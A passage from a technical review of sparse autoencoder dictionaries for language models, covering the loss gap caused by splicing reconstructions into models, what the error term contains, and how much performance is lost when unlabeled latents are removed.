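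Three groups measured Gemma-2-2B, each on a different kind of text, and the gap was close to 0.1 nats each time. With the original Chinchilla constants, though, the three gaps convert to 67%, 58% and 40% of the training compute. Most of that spread comes from using the same loss floor for all three kinds of text.

The Wikipedia figures are probably too optimistic for other text. Delisle and Tan trained and tested their dictionaries on encyclopedia paragraphs of at most 128 tokens, so the dictionaries never had to represent code or dialogue. With these dictionaries, the models' losses match those of models trained with between 33% (Pythia-6.9B) and 80% (GPT-2) of the original compute, well above the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4. The GPT-4 gap may not be much larger in nats, because a stronger model has less reducible loss.

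Larger models don't reliably have smaller gaps. In the Pythia family, the gap falls from 0.159 to 0.108 nats between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, then more than doubles at 6.9 billion. Each of these figures comes from one dictionary and 256 short text sequences, so a single poorly trained dictionary could explain the jump.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a negative gap, with the loss falling by 0.206 nats when a dictionary's reconstruction was written back into the model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already seen this effect at one attention layer of Gemma, where mismatched text caused it, although *ScopeSAE*'s authors believe they were the first to report it. *ScopeSAE* uses a target token to help select the layer to splice. In the run that gave the 0.206 figure, the target was the model's own most likely next token, so the choice of layer may add information that an ordinary splice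 would not.

### How the gap shrinks as dictionaries grow

Delisle and Tan enlarged dictionaries for GPT-2 both by adding latents and by letting more of them be active on each token. Increasing the total from 1,536 to 6,144 latents, with 64 active, reduced the squared error by 26%. Increasing the number active from 32 to 128, with 3,072 in total, reduced it by 38%. The loss gap should shrink too, although it has a regular relationship with squared error only while the number of active latents stays fixed.

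Allowing more active latents is therefore the more effective way to reduce the error, but it makes the description of each activation longer, so developers compromise. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends that most users choose dictionaries with about 262,000 latents, of which 30 to 60 are active per token. At that sparsity, reducing the error further requires a larger dictionary or better training.

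### What the error term contains

Adding latents removes only part of the error. Engels and colleagues studied what remains, using published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error vector $e$ from the original activation $x$, which splits the error in two:

$$e = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{r}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

A linear map fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on another 97,000 explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the dictionary. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. Large and small dictionaries had their biggest errors on the same tokens.

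If a dictionary lacks a direction that the model uses, the strength of that direction can usually still be recovered from the activation with a linear map, so the error from missing latents should be in the linear part. Consistent with this, when the researchers compared dictionaries of different widths in the middle layers, with a fixed number of active latents, the linear part of the error shrank as the dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same. If that trend continues, adding latents will never remove the whole error at that sparsity.

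The nonlinear part is also somewhat harder to turn into labeled latents. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error from a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. Both left more than half of the variance unexplained, 59% for the nonlinear part and 54% for the linear part. The latents for the nonlinear part also scored about five percentage points lower when a language model tried to predict their activity from labels.

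A poor encoder doesn't explain the nonlinear part of the error. The researchers kept the output directions of their dictionaries but replaced the encoder with a slower search for good latent values on each token. Unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part hardly changed.

To find out which part of the error harms the model, researchers replaced the layer 20 activations of Gemma 2 9B with the dictionary's reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Each part restored lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have done slightly better. In the dictionary with 16,000 latents, about 60 of them active at a time, the two parts are about equally large, so each accounts for roughly half of the loss gap. If the nonlinear error can't be reduced below some level, the loss gap would therefore have a minimum too.

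Restoring the linear part improves the model's performance but does not help with labeling, because the improvement comes through a matrix, $B$, that nobody has described in words. $B$ is applied to the whole original activation and its output bypasses the latents, much like the direct linear map in the transcoder that Paulo and Belrose used.

### Is the error worse than a random one?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether a dictionary's errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions and, separately, with random points at the same distance from the original. Over 2 million tokens, reconstructions in the residual stream raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, and the loss about 2 to 4 times as much. The gap remained when he altered only one token per text, so the cause could not be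 related errors building up across tokens. For autoencoders on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

The result suggested that autoencoders make systematic errors in directions that affect the model's output. But the comparison favors the random points. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most others. The random points spread their error evenly over all 768 dimensions, so much of it falls in directions where real activations barely vary, and the later layers may be insensitive to changes there.

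Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with more realistic errors. They took the difference between two activations from unrelated texts, scaled it to the length of the dictionary's error, and added it to the original activation. They also tried the difference between two artificial activations with the same covariance as real ones. Both kinds of error changed the output much more than evenly spread noise did, and on average about as much as the dictionary's error did. At layer 6, the effect of the artificial version was close to that of the dictionary's error for dictionaries of several sparsities. How closely they matched varied considerably across layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why.

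This result removes most of the evidence that dictionary errors are unusually harmful, but it doesn't shrink the loss gap. It also means that training a dictionary on squared error does little to keep its errors away from directions the model uses, since those errors do about as much damage as a typical difference between two activations of the same length.

### How a dictionary can explain 99.96% of the variance and still lose performance

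Squared error depends only on the length of the error, while the loss also depends on its direction. In the invented example about the capital of France, removing the error term (0.4, −0.2, 0) lowered the probability of "Paris" from 88% to 82%. Removing an error of (0.26, 0.26, 0.26), which has about the same length, would leave the probabilities unchanged because it subtracts the same amount from all three numbers.

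In many real models, one direction makes squared error especially misleading. On a few tokens, often the first in a text, some dimensions of the residual stream take enormous values, known as massive activations. Early MLP blocks produce them, and attention heads in later layers concentrate on those tokens. The direction along which activations vary most, called the first principal component or PC1, can then hold nearly all of the variance. If $w$ is its share and $u$ is the fraction of variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained, then

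$$u_{\text{total}} = w\,u_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,u_{\text{rest}}$$

Autoencoders reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.89% of the variance, and Delisle and Tan found that their dictionary left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. The total unexplained fraction is therefore 0.0011 × 0.33, or about 0.04%, which gives an explained-variance score of 99.96%.

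| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, outside PC1 | Loss gap | Loss gap with PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 6.7% | 22% | 0.080 | 0.078 |
| GPT-2 small | 97% | 0.44% | 14% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 0.83% | 26% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 1.3% | 28% | 0.238 | 0.213 |

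Measuring a dictionary's error by variance is no substitute for running the model and measuring the loss. By total variance, the Qwen dictionary is by far the best of the five and the Gemma dictionary the worst, but Gemma has the smallest loss gap and Qwen's is over 40% larger. Measuring only the variance outside PC1 helps, but Llama and Pythia-6.9B have similar errors by that measure and their loss gaps differ by a factor of more than two.

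The last column of the table shows the effect of a repair that Delisle and Tan call a bypass. They subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the dictionary on what remains, and add the original component back before the model continues. This cut Qwen's loss gap by 44%. The bypass helps because an ordinary dictionary wastes many of its active latents on PC1. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active latents pointed partly along PC1, leaving almost none to represent the rest of the activation. In Qwen, even ordinary tokens had about 27 such latents.

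The bypass gives the dictionary one extra number per token. When the researchers allowed only 63 active latents plus the PC1 component, Qwen kept 99.4% of the reduction in squared error outside PC1, so the extra number doesn't explain the reduction. But the PC1 component reaches the later layers without passing through a latent, so anyone doing a labeled-only run would have to decide whether PC1 has an adequate label or must also be removed.

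Published dictionaries differ in how much massive activations distort their scores. In Google's first Gemma Scope release, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the unexplained share of variance outside PC1 is typically 2% to 5% larger than the total unexplained share. It is about twice the total for Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 times the total for Qwen Scope, unless the test leaves out the most extreme tokens. Delisle and Tan checked only variance for these releases, so the ratios don't show how large the dictionaries' loss gaps are.

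### Training the dictionary on the model's output

If squared error is a poor guide to performance, the dictionary can instead be trained to preserve the model's predictions. In end-to-end training, researchers run the original model on a text, run it again with the dictionary's reconstruction spliced in, and compute the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. They then backpropagate this divergence through the later layers and adjust the dictionary to reduce it, keeping the model's own weights fixed.

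Chen and colleagues compared standard and end-to-end dictionary training on Gemma-2-2B, which has an original loss of 2.476 on their text. With the standard dictionary, the loss fell to 2.60 after 59 hours of training but never to 2.59. With the end-to-end dictionary, it fell to 2.60 after 37 hours and 2.57 after 243 hours, about 0.09 nats above the original. On Llama-3.2-1B, the loss never fell to 2.73 with the standard dictionary. With the end-to-end dictionary, it fell to about 2.67 after 213 hours, 0.12 nats above the original. The researchers stopped both end-to-end runs before the dictionaries had clearly finished learning, so longer training might have reduced the loss further.

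An end-to-end dictionary doesn't have to reconstruct the activation accurately, and Lee and Heimersheim note that such dictionaries generally have large squared errors but low KL divergence. When they lengthened these errors in GPT-2, the output barely changed until the errors reached a length of about 50, then changed sharply. Two real activations at the layer they tested are about 82 apart on average. Training had apparently moved the errors into directions that hardly affect the output at ordinary lengths.

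A low loss gap can mean either that the dictionary has captured what the model uses or that it leads the later layers to the same prediction by a different route. One variant of end-to-end training tries to rule out the different route by also penalizing differences in the later layers' activations. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along individual latent directions and found that end-to-end latents, trained with or without this penalty, affected the output no more than standard latents did. However, they held the number of active latents roughly constant, which may be unfair to dictionaries that preserve more performance at the same sparsity.

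### Adapting the model to the dictionary

Chen and colleagues left the dictionary alone and changed the model around it. They used low-rank adaptation, a cheap way to fine-tune a model by adding a small correction to each weight matrix $W$:

$$Wx \;\rightarrow\; Wx + ABx$$

$A$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $B$ a short, wide one, so together they have far fewer entries than $W$. The researchers froze the original weights and the dictionary, spliced in the reconstruction, and trained only $A$ and $B$. They again trained toward the original model's predictions, with KL divergence as the loss.

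After 15 million tokens of training, the adapters closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap for a range of Gemma Scope dictionaries, leaving a gap of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. The improvement was largest for dictionaries with few active latents, which had more room to improve. On the Gemma-2-2B dictionary from the end-to-end comparison, adaptation lowered the loss to about 2.55, below what end-to-end training reached, in less than half the time. On Llama-3.2-1B, adaptation lowered the loss faster at first but ended at about 2.70, above the end-to-end result.

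The gain on benchmarks was smaller. The researchers tested three sizes of Gemma 2 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and benchmark | Original | Dictionary | Dictionary and adapters | Adapters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, MMLU | 49.3 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
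| 2B, HellaSwag | 55.0 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 56.0 |
| 9B, MMLU | 70.0 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 68.8 |
| 9B, HellaSwag | 61.2 | 58.3 | 59.6 | 61.9 |
| 27B, MMLU | 72.1 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 |
| 27B, HellaSwag | 65.3 | 61.0 | 62.7 | 65.5 |

Adaptation recovered between about a quarter and just under half of the points lost to the splice. The standard errors were 0.3 to 0.5 points, so the largest model's 0.4-point gain on MMLU could be due to chance. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the standard errors were about 1.6 points, larger than most of the differences.

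Although loss improved on average, on 37% of tokens the adapted model did worse than the unadapted model with the same dictionary. Most of the benefit came from small improvements spread over many tokens.

### Does an adapted model still explain the original?

The loss depends partly on which layers the researchers adapt. With the Gemma Scope dictionaries, they adapted only the layers after the splice, so the encoder received the same activations as in the original model and every latent kept its value on every token. With their own TopK dictionaries, they also adapted the earlier layers, so the latents describe the activations of a slightly different model, and labels written for the original may no longer fit.

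Even when only later layers change, the loss gap before adaptation measures how much the original later layers lose when they receive the reconstruction, while the gap after adaptation measures how much the modified layers lose. If a small adjustment makes the predictions much better, then some of the missing performance was recoverable from the latents, but the original layers could not recover it. The adapters may also compensate in ways that have little to do with the latents, such as shifting probability toward words that are common in general.

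Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that the adaptation does not change the model drastically. Adapting only the first layer after the splice gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all later layers. With the adapters in place, the later activations were also slightly closer to the original model's than with the dictionary alone. This makes it less likely that the adapted model reaches the same predictions in a completely different way.

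The authors acknowledge that interpretability research normally studies a model with fixed weights, and that changing the model is unacceptable for some purposes. They also haven't shown that adaptation helps researchers find more accurate explanations of particular behaviors. The adapted gap is the relevant number for building a model that works well with a dictionary. To estimate how much of an existing model the latents account for, it is better to use the unadapted gap, because the adapters are unlabeled weights that contribute to the adapted model's performance.

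### Splicing several layers at once

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of more than one splice by inserting up to 15 dictionaries into Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The dictionaries came from the Llama Scope release and have 131,072 latents each, of which 50 are active per token.

| Dictionaries | Spliced layers | Loss, original weights | Loss, adapted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
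| 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 5 | every 6th, from 6 to 30 | 9.88 | 2.94 |
| 7 | every 4th, from 4 to 28 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 10 | every 3rd, from 3 to 30 | 9.89 | 3.36 |
| 15 | every 2nd, from 2 to 30 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

Adding two dictionaries raises the loss by about 1 nat, and adding two more raises it by more than 6 nats. Llama has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 11.8 nats. With 15 dictionaries, the unadapted model's loss is barely lower than that.

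The damage probably grows so quickly because each dictionary was trained on activations from an intact model. After the first splice, the next encoder receives an activation that already contains an error, represents this unfamiliar input less accurately, and passes a larger error to the next dictionary. The damage depends on more than the number of splices, since seven dictionaries did less damage than five in a different set of layers.

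Adaptation helps much more with several dictionaries than with one. The adapted model with three dictionaries has a lower loss than the unadapted model with one. But with 15 dictionaries, even the adapted model gives the correct token a typical probability of only 0.3%, compared with about 11% for one dictionary.

Replacing parts of a model with transcoders disrupts the model less, since the rest of the residual stream bypasses them. Transcoders also make it easier to trace how latents affect one another. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* explains that the direct connections between transcoder latents become linear once researchers hold the attention patterns fixed. The same release includes cross-layer transcoders that cover every MLP block of a model, according to Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*.

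Errors can still accumulate when transcoders replace every MLP block at once. Earlier reconstructions alter the residual stream that later transcoders take as input and that attention heads use to compute their patterns. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model with cross-layer transcoders replacing all its MLP blocks chose the same next token as the original in about half of cases. This agreement rate can't be converted into nats, because it counts a switch between two nearly tied good continuations the same as a nonsensical prediction.

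## How much more is lost when the unlabeled latents are removed?

No published experiment seems to have removed latents by label score and measured the resulting loss. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) does something similar. It deletes latents to erase a concept, optionally after Claude 3.5 Sonnet filters them by interpretability, but it doesn't measure how well the model still predicts general text. Paulo and Belrose set latents of Pythia 160M to zero, but they did so as a baseline for simulating the latents from their labels.

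Indirect evidence suggests that removing the unlabeled latents could hurt performance much more than their number alone would indicate, because the latents that fire most often tend to be the hardest to label.

### How to run the experiment

Researchers would need a dictionary with a score for every label, and text that played no part in writing or scoring the labels. They could then take these steps:

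1. Choose a threshold $t$ and count latent $i$ as labeled if its score $s_i$ is at least $t$.
2. Remove the error term and all other latents, so that the later layers receive
$$\hat{x}_t = b + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge t} z_i d_i$$
3. Measure the loss gap, $G(t)$.
4. Repeat with a range of thresholds.

At the lowest threshold every latent stays, so $G(0)$ is the full-dictionary gap, and removing the unlabeled latents widens the gap by $G(t) - G(0)$. When $t$ is above the highest score, only the bias is left. If the gap barely grows until the threshold is high, the poorly labeled latents contribute little that the later layers use. A jump at a low threshold means that a few of the worst-labeled latents matter a great deal.

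The sweep is necessary because researchers disagree about when a latent counts as interpretable. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) requires a score of at least 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Others use an intruder test, in which the evaluator sees five text snippets and picks the one that doesn't activate the latent. The test needs no written label, and guessing is right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, took this test themselves on 56 latents from a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven, so the labeled share would depend heavily on the threshold with this test too.

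### Controls

Removing any latents, labeled or not, removes part of the activation, so a large gap doesn't show that unlabeled latents matter more than labeled ones. To check whether they do, researchers can put the unlabeled latents back and remove the same number of labeled ones that fire equally often and equally strongly. If the loss rises by the same amount, the increase depends on how much they removed, not on whether the latents had labels.

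The matching can fail if few labeled latents fire as often as the unlabeled ones. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had a similar problem with a model that predicts protein structure. To test whether more stable latents are easier to interpret, the researchers compared stable and unstable latents with the same firing frequency. They found no difference, because the matching had put both groups in a high-frequency range where almost no latent was clearly interpretable. In a language model, the most frequent unlabeled latents may have no labeled counterparts, so the control would cover only the other unlabeled latents.

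**Zero or mean ablation.** In the formula above, every unlabeled latent is set to zero. With mean ablation, the later layers receive its average value $\bar{z}_i$ instead:

$$\hat{x}_t^{\text{mean}} = b + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge t} z_i d_i + \sum_{i:\, s_i < t} \bar{z}_i d_i$$

The last sum, like the bias, is the same on every token. The choice hardly matters for a latent that fires on one token in a thousand with a value of 5, because its average is 0.005. It matters more for a latent that fires on half of all tokens with a value of 20, because its average is 10.

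*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes that an intervention is valid only if the model's training covered the altered states. Neither method meets this standard, because ordinary language models never encounter activations with missing latents during training. Reporting results from both methods would give a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar input.

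**Refitting the surviving latents.** The encoder computes the labeled latents' values for use alongside the unlabeled ones. When the unlabeled latents are removed, different values may give a better approximation. Gao and colleagues tested this kind of correction on complete dictionaries. For each token, they kept the same set of active latents and adjusted only their values, keeping them nonnegative, to minimize the squared error. This noticeably reduced both the squared error and the model's loss.

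In the invented example about the capital of France, refitting would raise "places in France" from 2.5 to 2.7 and the probability of "Paris" in the labeled-only run from 57% to 59%. The improvement is small because the missing latent points at a right angle to "places in France", so no value of the labeled latent can replace it. Directions in a real dictionary overlap more, so refitting could help more. But the refitted values depend on the whole original activation, including its unlabeled parts, so a labeled latent could take on values that no longer fit its label. The refitted gap should therefore appear beside the ordinary one.

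### Why the two losses need not add up

To separate the effects of the error term and the unlabeled latents, researchers need four runs, with each part either kept or removed. Here are the loss gaps for the example about France, in nats:

| | Error term kept | Error term removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Unlabeled latent kept** | 0 | 0.08 |
| **Unlabeled latent removed** | 0.23 | 0.43 |

Removing the two parts separately raises the loss by 0.08 and 0.23 nats, or 0.31 in total, but removing them together raises it by 0.43. Both parts raise the probability of "Paris" relative to "Lyon". The intact model gives "Paris" a much higher probability, so removing one part has a limited effect. That removal narrows the gap, so removing the other part then raises the loss by more than it would have alone.

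The error term can also partly offset the unlabeled latent. If it were (−0.4, 0.2, 0), it would favor "Lyon", and removing only the latent would increase the loss by 0.51 nats, while removing both would increase it by 0.23. Similarly, *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that in vision models, a subset of latents can give the correct class a higher score than the full reconstruction does.

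Keeping the error term can also let some of what a deleted latent represents reach the later layers. This happens when the older sparsity penalty has shrunk the latent's values, because the missing part of its contribution ends up in the error term.

In an experiment reported on Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's interpretability site, switching to a penalty based on the tanh function improved the balance between sparsity and reconstruction error but made the latents significantly less interpretable. Such a dictionary could have a smaller full-dictionary gap but a larger labeled-only gap than the one it replaces.

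Unlabeled latents can also cancel each other out, so removing two together may look harmless even though removing either one alone would change the output. An ordinary labeled-only run can miss this because it tries only one combination, the removal of every unlabeled latent at once. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a model's weights into parts, uses a stricter test in which the output should stay the same whichever combination of unimportant parts researchers remove. There are too many combinations to try, so the method samples some at random and searches for especially damaging ones.

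### A dictionary with 90% of its latents labeled

Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents, and 9,000 have labels that pass the threshold. Each labeled latent fires on 0.3% of tokens, and each of the other 1,000 fires on 2.3%. An average token then activates 27 labeled and 23 unlabeled latents, so labeled latents account for 54% of all firings.

Suppose also that the model's losses are as follows:

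| Run | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.50 |
| All latents, no error term | 2.60 |
| Labeled latents only | 3.60 |
| Unlabeled latents only | 5.10 |
| Bias only | 7.60 |

Together, the latents lower the loss by 5 nats, from 7.60 to 2.60. The labeled ones alone lower it by 4 nats, or 80% of the total. But removing the labeled latents from the full set raises the loss by only 2.5 nats, or 50%. The percentages differ because the two groups carry some of the same information, so the unlabeled latents can partly make up for the missing labeled ones.

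The labeled share is therefore 90% by count, 54% by firings, and 80% or 50% by loss. Under the original Chinchilla constants, the full-dictionary run matches the loss of a model trained with 47% of the original compute, and the labeled-only run matches one trained with about 0.4%. The labeled latents recover most of the loss, but the model still performs far worse with them alone than with the whole dictionary.

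How often and how strongly each latent fires is not enough to predict these losses. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that statistics of a model's activations and outputs on natural text generally don't determine what happens when someone changes an activation. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked latents by how closely their activity was associated with the model's output. Deleting the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but deleting the 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%, even though this changed the activation only a quarter as much.

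The effect of deleting one latent can be estimated from the model's gradient, which gives the change in the output for a small change in the activation. Across four combinations of model and dictionary, Guo and colleagues found that the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, while a linear fit to the activations did so in only 17% to 35%. The gradient could help find the unlabeled latents that matter most, but adding up these estimates for thousands of latents would miss the interactions between them.

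A labeled-only run can also lose a concept that has a well-labeled latent in the dictionary. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the latents active on a noun alone with those active on the same noun after a compatible adjective. Some of the noun's latents dropped out after the adjective, although a phrase such as "yellow shovel" should keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". If unlabeled latents replace them in such phrases, removing the unlabeled latents deletes the concept there, even though the concept still counts as labeled.

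### Weighting interpretability by frequency

Studies usually summarize a dictionary's interpretability as an average over randomly chosen latents. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), for example, follows the SAEBench procedure and averages the scores of 100 latents per dictionary. In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that this can be misleading, because an uninterpretable latent that is active all the time counts no more than one that almost never fires. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by firing frequency. If $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires and $M$ is the number of latents, the two averages are

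$$\bar{s}_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \bar{s}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The weighted average is the expected score of a latent picked at random from all the firings on a text. Suppose the labeled latents in the 10,000-latent dictionary score 0.80 on average and the unlabeled ones score 0.40. The uniform average is then 0.76, and the weighted average is 0.62.

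Their extreme case is a dictionary in which very many latents each detect one specific pair of adjacent tokens, and a few uninterpretable latents reconstruct everything else. The uniform average would be excellent, but a labeled-only run would remove the few uninterpretable latents and lose nearly everything except the token pairs.

To see how much the weighting matters, Smith and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Uniform averages of the scores showed no clear pattern. When they weighted the scores by firing frequency, nearly all types of dictionary scored lower as the number of active latents per token increased. In the dictionaries they examined more closely, scores also tended to fall as firing frequency rose, at every level of sparsity.

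This is the best available evidence that unlabeled latents make up a larger share of firings than of latents. It doesn't show how large the difference in loss would be, because a latent can fire often and still have little effect on the predictions.

The researchers also tried to prevent very frequent latents from forming. The usual sparsity penalty depends only on the average number of active latents, so one latent that fires on 10% of tokens costs as much as ten that each fire on 1%. They added a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

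$$\text{penalty} \propto \sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

With $p_0$ at 10%, the penalty is 0.20 for the single frequent latent and 0.11 for the ten rarer ones together. This penalty removed most of the very frequent latents and made the reconstruction only slightly worse at the same sparsity. The weighted scores tended to be better than the standard version's.

Smith and colleagues are unsure whether this is real progress. The penalty may split an uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones that are just as uninterpretable. It may also remove meaningful latents that nobody has interpreted yet.

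### What very frequent latents do

Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. To find out where dense latents come from, they removed the directions of these latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of latents that fire less often, dense latents still formed. This suggests that the activations themselves contain signals present on many tokens.

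A penalty on frequent latents would then either push these signals into the error term or spread them over rarer latents. The first would raise the share of latents that count as labeled, but it wouldn't improve a labeled-only run, which also removes the error term.

Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of dense latent, and many would be difficult to label from the text snippets that activate them:

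- Position latents track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. A labeling model that sees only short snippets can hardly recognize the distance from the start of the text.
- Alphabet latents make the model more or less likely to output tokens that begin with a particular letter. They account for about a fifth of the dense latents at layer 25. Like the latent for words about reputation, they are easier to describe by their effect than by their input.
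- Context-binding latents seem to represent whatever a particular text is about, so their meaning changes from one text to the next.
- Some latents mainly affect how confident the model is, and the tokens on which they fire show no obvious pattern.

The context-binding latents are a particular problem for labeled-only runs. Sun and colleagues strengthened them while the model was writing and had another language model judge whether the result matched examples of what the latents had responded to. For the 11 pairs of latents with the clearest effects, the verdict was uncertain in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Such a latent may be understandable within one document but have no single label that works across documents, so a threshold would probably remove it.

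There is only partial evidence on how much ablating dense latents hurts performance. Sun and colleagues ablated individual confidence-related latents by replacing the activation along each latent's direction with a constant. They then measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. Ablating some of these latents changed the entropy much more than ablating latents from a random sample of 50, while ablating others had a negligible effect. In the clearest case, ablation made the model more confident. Making a well-calibrated model more confident increases its loss on average, because the loss rises more when the model is wrong than it falls when the model is right. But the researchers didn't report the change in loss, and they ablated the latents only one at a time.

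Many dense latents also come in pairs that point in opposite directions, one for each end of the same scale. If only one latent in a pair passes the threshold, the labeled-only run keeps one end of the scale and loses the other. One such pair usually reconstructs most of the first principal component and generally has no obvious interpretation. Removing that pair could lower performance a lot for reasons that have little to do with missing concepts.

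Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found. They suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

### Keeping only the strongest latents

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, measured the loss from removing latents for reasons other than their labels. It did this at layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B while preparing to simulate latents from their labels. The dictionary has about 131,000 latents, of which about 50 are active on a typical token. On 100 sequences of 64 tokens, the researchers kept a fixed number of the active latents, either the most active on each token or a random selection, and removed the rest along with the error term. They compared both versions with the full-dictionary run.

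When the researchers kept the most active latents, fewer than half were enough to recover a large part of the loss. Keeping only the top 20% brought the KL divergence from the original model to the same order of magnitude as in the full-dictionary run. When they chose latents at random, the model needed most of the active latents to perform similarly. They caution that even a KL divergence of the same order of magnitude probably leaves the model significantly weaker.

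A labeled-only run would keep neither the strongest latents nor a random selection. Paulo and Belrose's intruder tests suggest that it might do somewhat better than a run with randomly chosen latents, because strong activations are easier to interpret than weak ones. But the tests compared strong and weak activations of the same latent, so a latent with strong activations doesn't necessarily have a good label. Smith and colleagues' results suggest that the most frequent latents often have poor labels.

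If labels had nothing to do with activation strength, keeping only the labeled latents in the dictionary with 54% of its firings labeled would be like keeping about half of the active latents at random, and in Gemma that was far from enough. The comparison is imperfect because EleutherAI drew a different selection for each token, so a latent missing on one token could be present on the next. A labeled-only run removes the same latents on every token, so any information that only they carry is lost throughout the text.

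Gao and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary with $k$ active latents and then tested it with a different number, $k'$. Each additional latent up to the original $k$ improved the reconstruction, so the strongest latents give a rough version of the activation and the weaker ones refine it. The squared error kept falling when $k'$ was slightly above $k$ but became substantially worse at higher values, although the loss was affected less. Training for $k$ and $4k$ at once largely solved this problem but made the result at $k$ slightly worse.

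Researchers can remove unlabeled latents from a TopK dictionary either before or after the encoder chooses its 50 strongest latents. Removing them afterward deletes 23 of the 50 and leaves 27. Removing them beforehand lets the encoder fill all 50 places with labeled latents, but 23 of those would normally have been too weak to be active. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a few of these extra latents might help, but many could make the reconstruction worse.

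## How much is lost when the labels themselves must supply the activations?

When Paulo and Belrose replaced the activations of one MLP block in Pythia 160M with activations predicted from English labels, the model predicted text about as badly as it did with the block deleted. The labels came from a standard pipeline, and many scored well. But almost every latent in a real dictionary is inactive on any given token, so a label can score well on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples and still predict activity far too often.

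A labeled-only run does not reveal this weakness, because the encoder still computes every value. Predicting activations from the label instead can miss tokens on which the latent is active, indicate activity where there is none, or get the strength wrong. Sensitivity, the share of active latents correctly predicted active, falls with each miss, and specificity, the share of inactive latents correctly predicted inactive, falls with each false alarm.

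### Token patterns instead of English

Gao and colleagues ran the test at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using token patterns instead of English sentences as labels. Having GPT-4 predict every latent on every token would have been too expensive, while a program can match token patterns with very little compute.

To build the patterns for a latent, they take a text that activates it and cut tokens from the beginning until they reach the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half its original strength or more. They then replace single tokens in this ending with padding, and if the latent stays active, that position becomes a wildcard. They also add padding at the front to test whether the latent depends on position in the text. They use up to 16 activating examples per latent. The results vary widely. One set of patterns was right 97% of the times it matched and covered 56% of the latent's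 activity, while another was right 6% of the time and covered 5%.

A matching pattern yields a simulated value $s$, which may be on a different scale from the true value $a$. Gao and colleagues therefore multiply it by a constant for each latent:

$$c = \frac{E[sa]}{E[s^2]}$$

This constant minimizes the average squared difference between $cs$ and $a$. It also corrects for unreliable patterns. Suppose a pattern matches 100 tokens, with $s = 1$ each time, and the latent is active on 60 of them with a value of 4. Then $c = 240/100 = 2.4$, so the simulation predicts 2.4 on all 100 tokens. If the pattern were right only 6% of the time, $c$ would be close to zero and the pattern would add little error.

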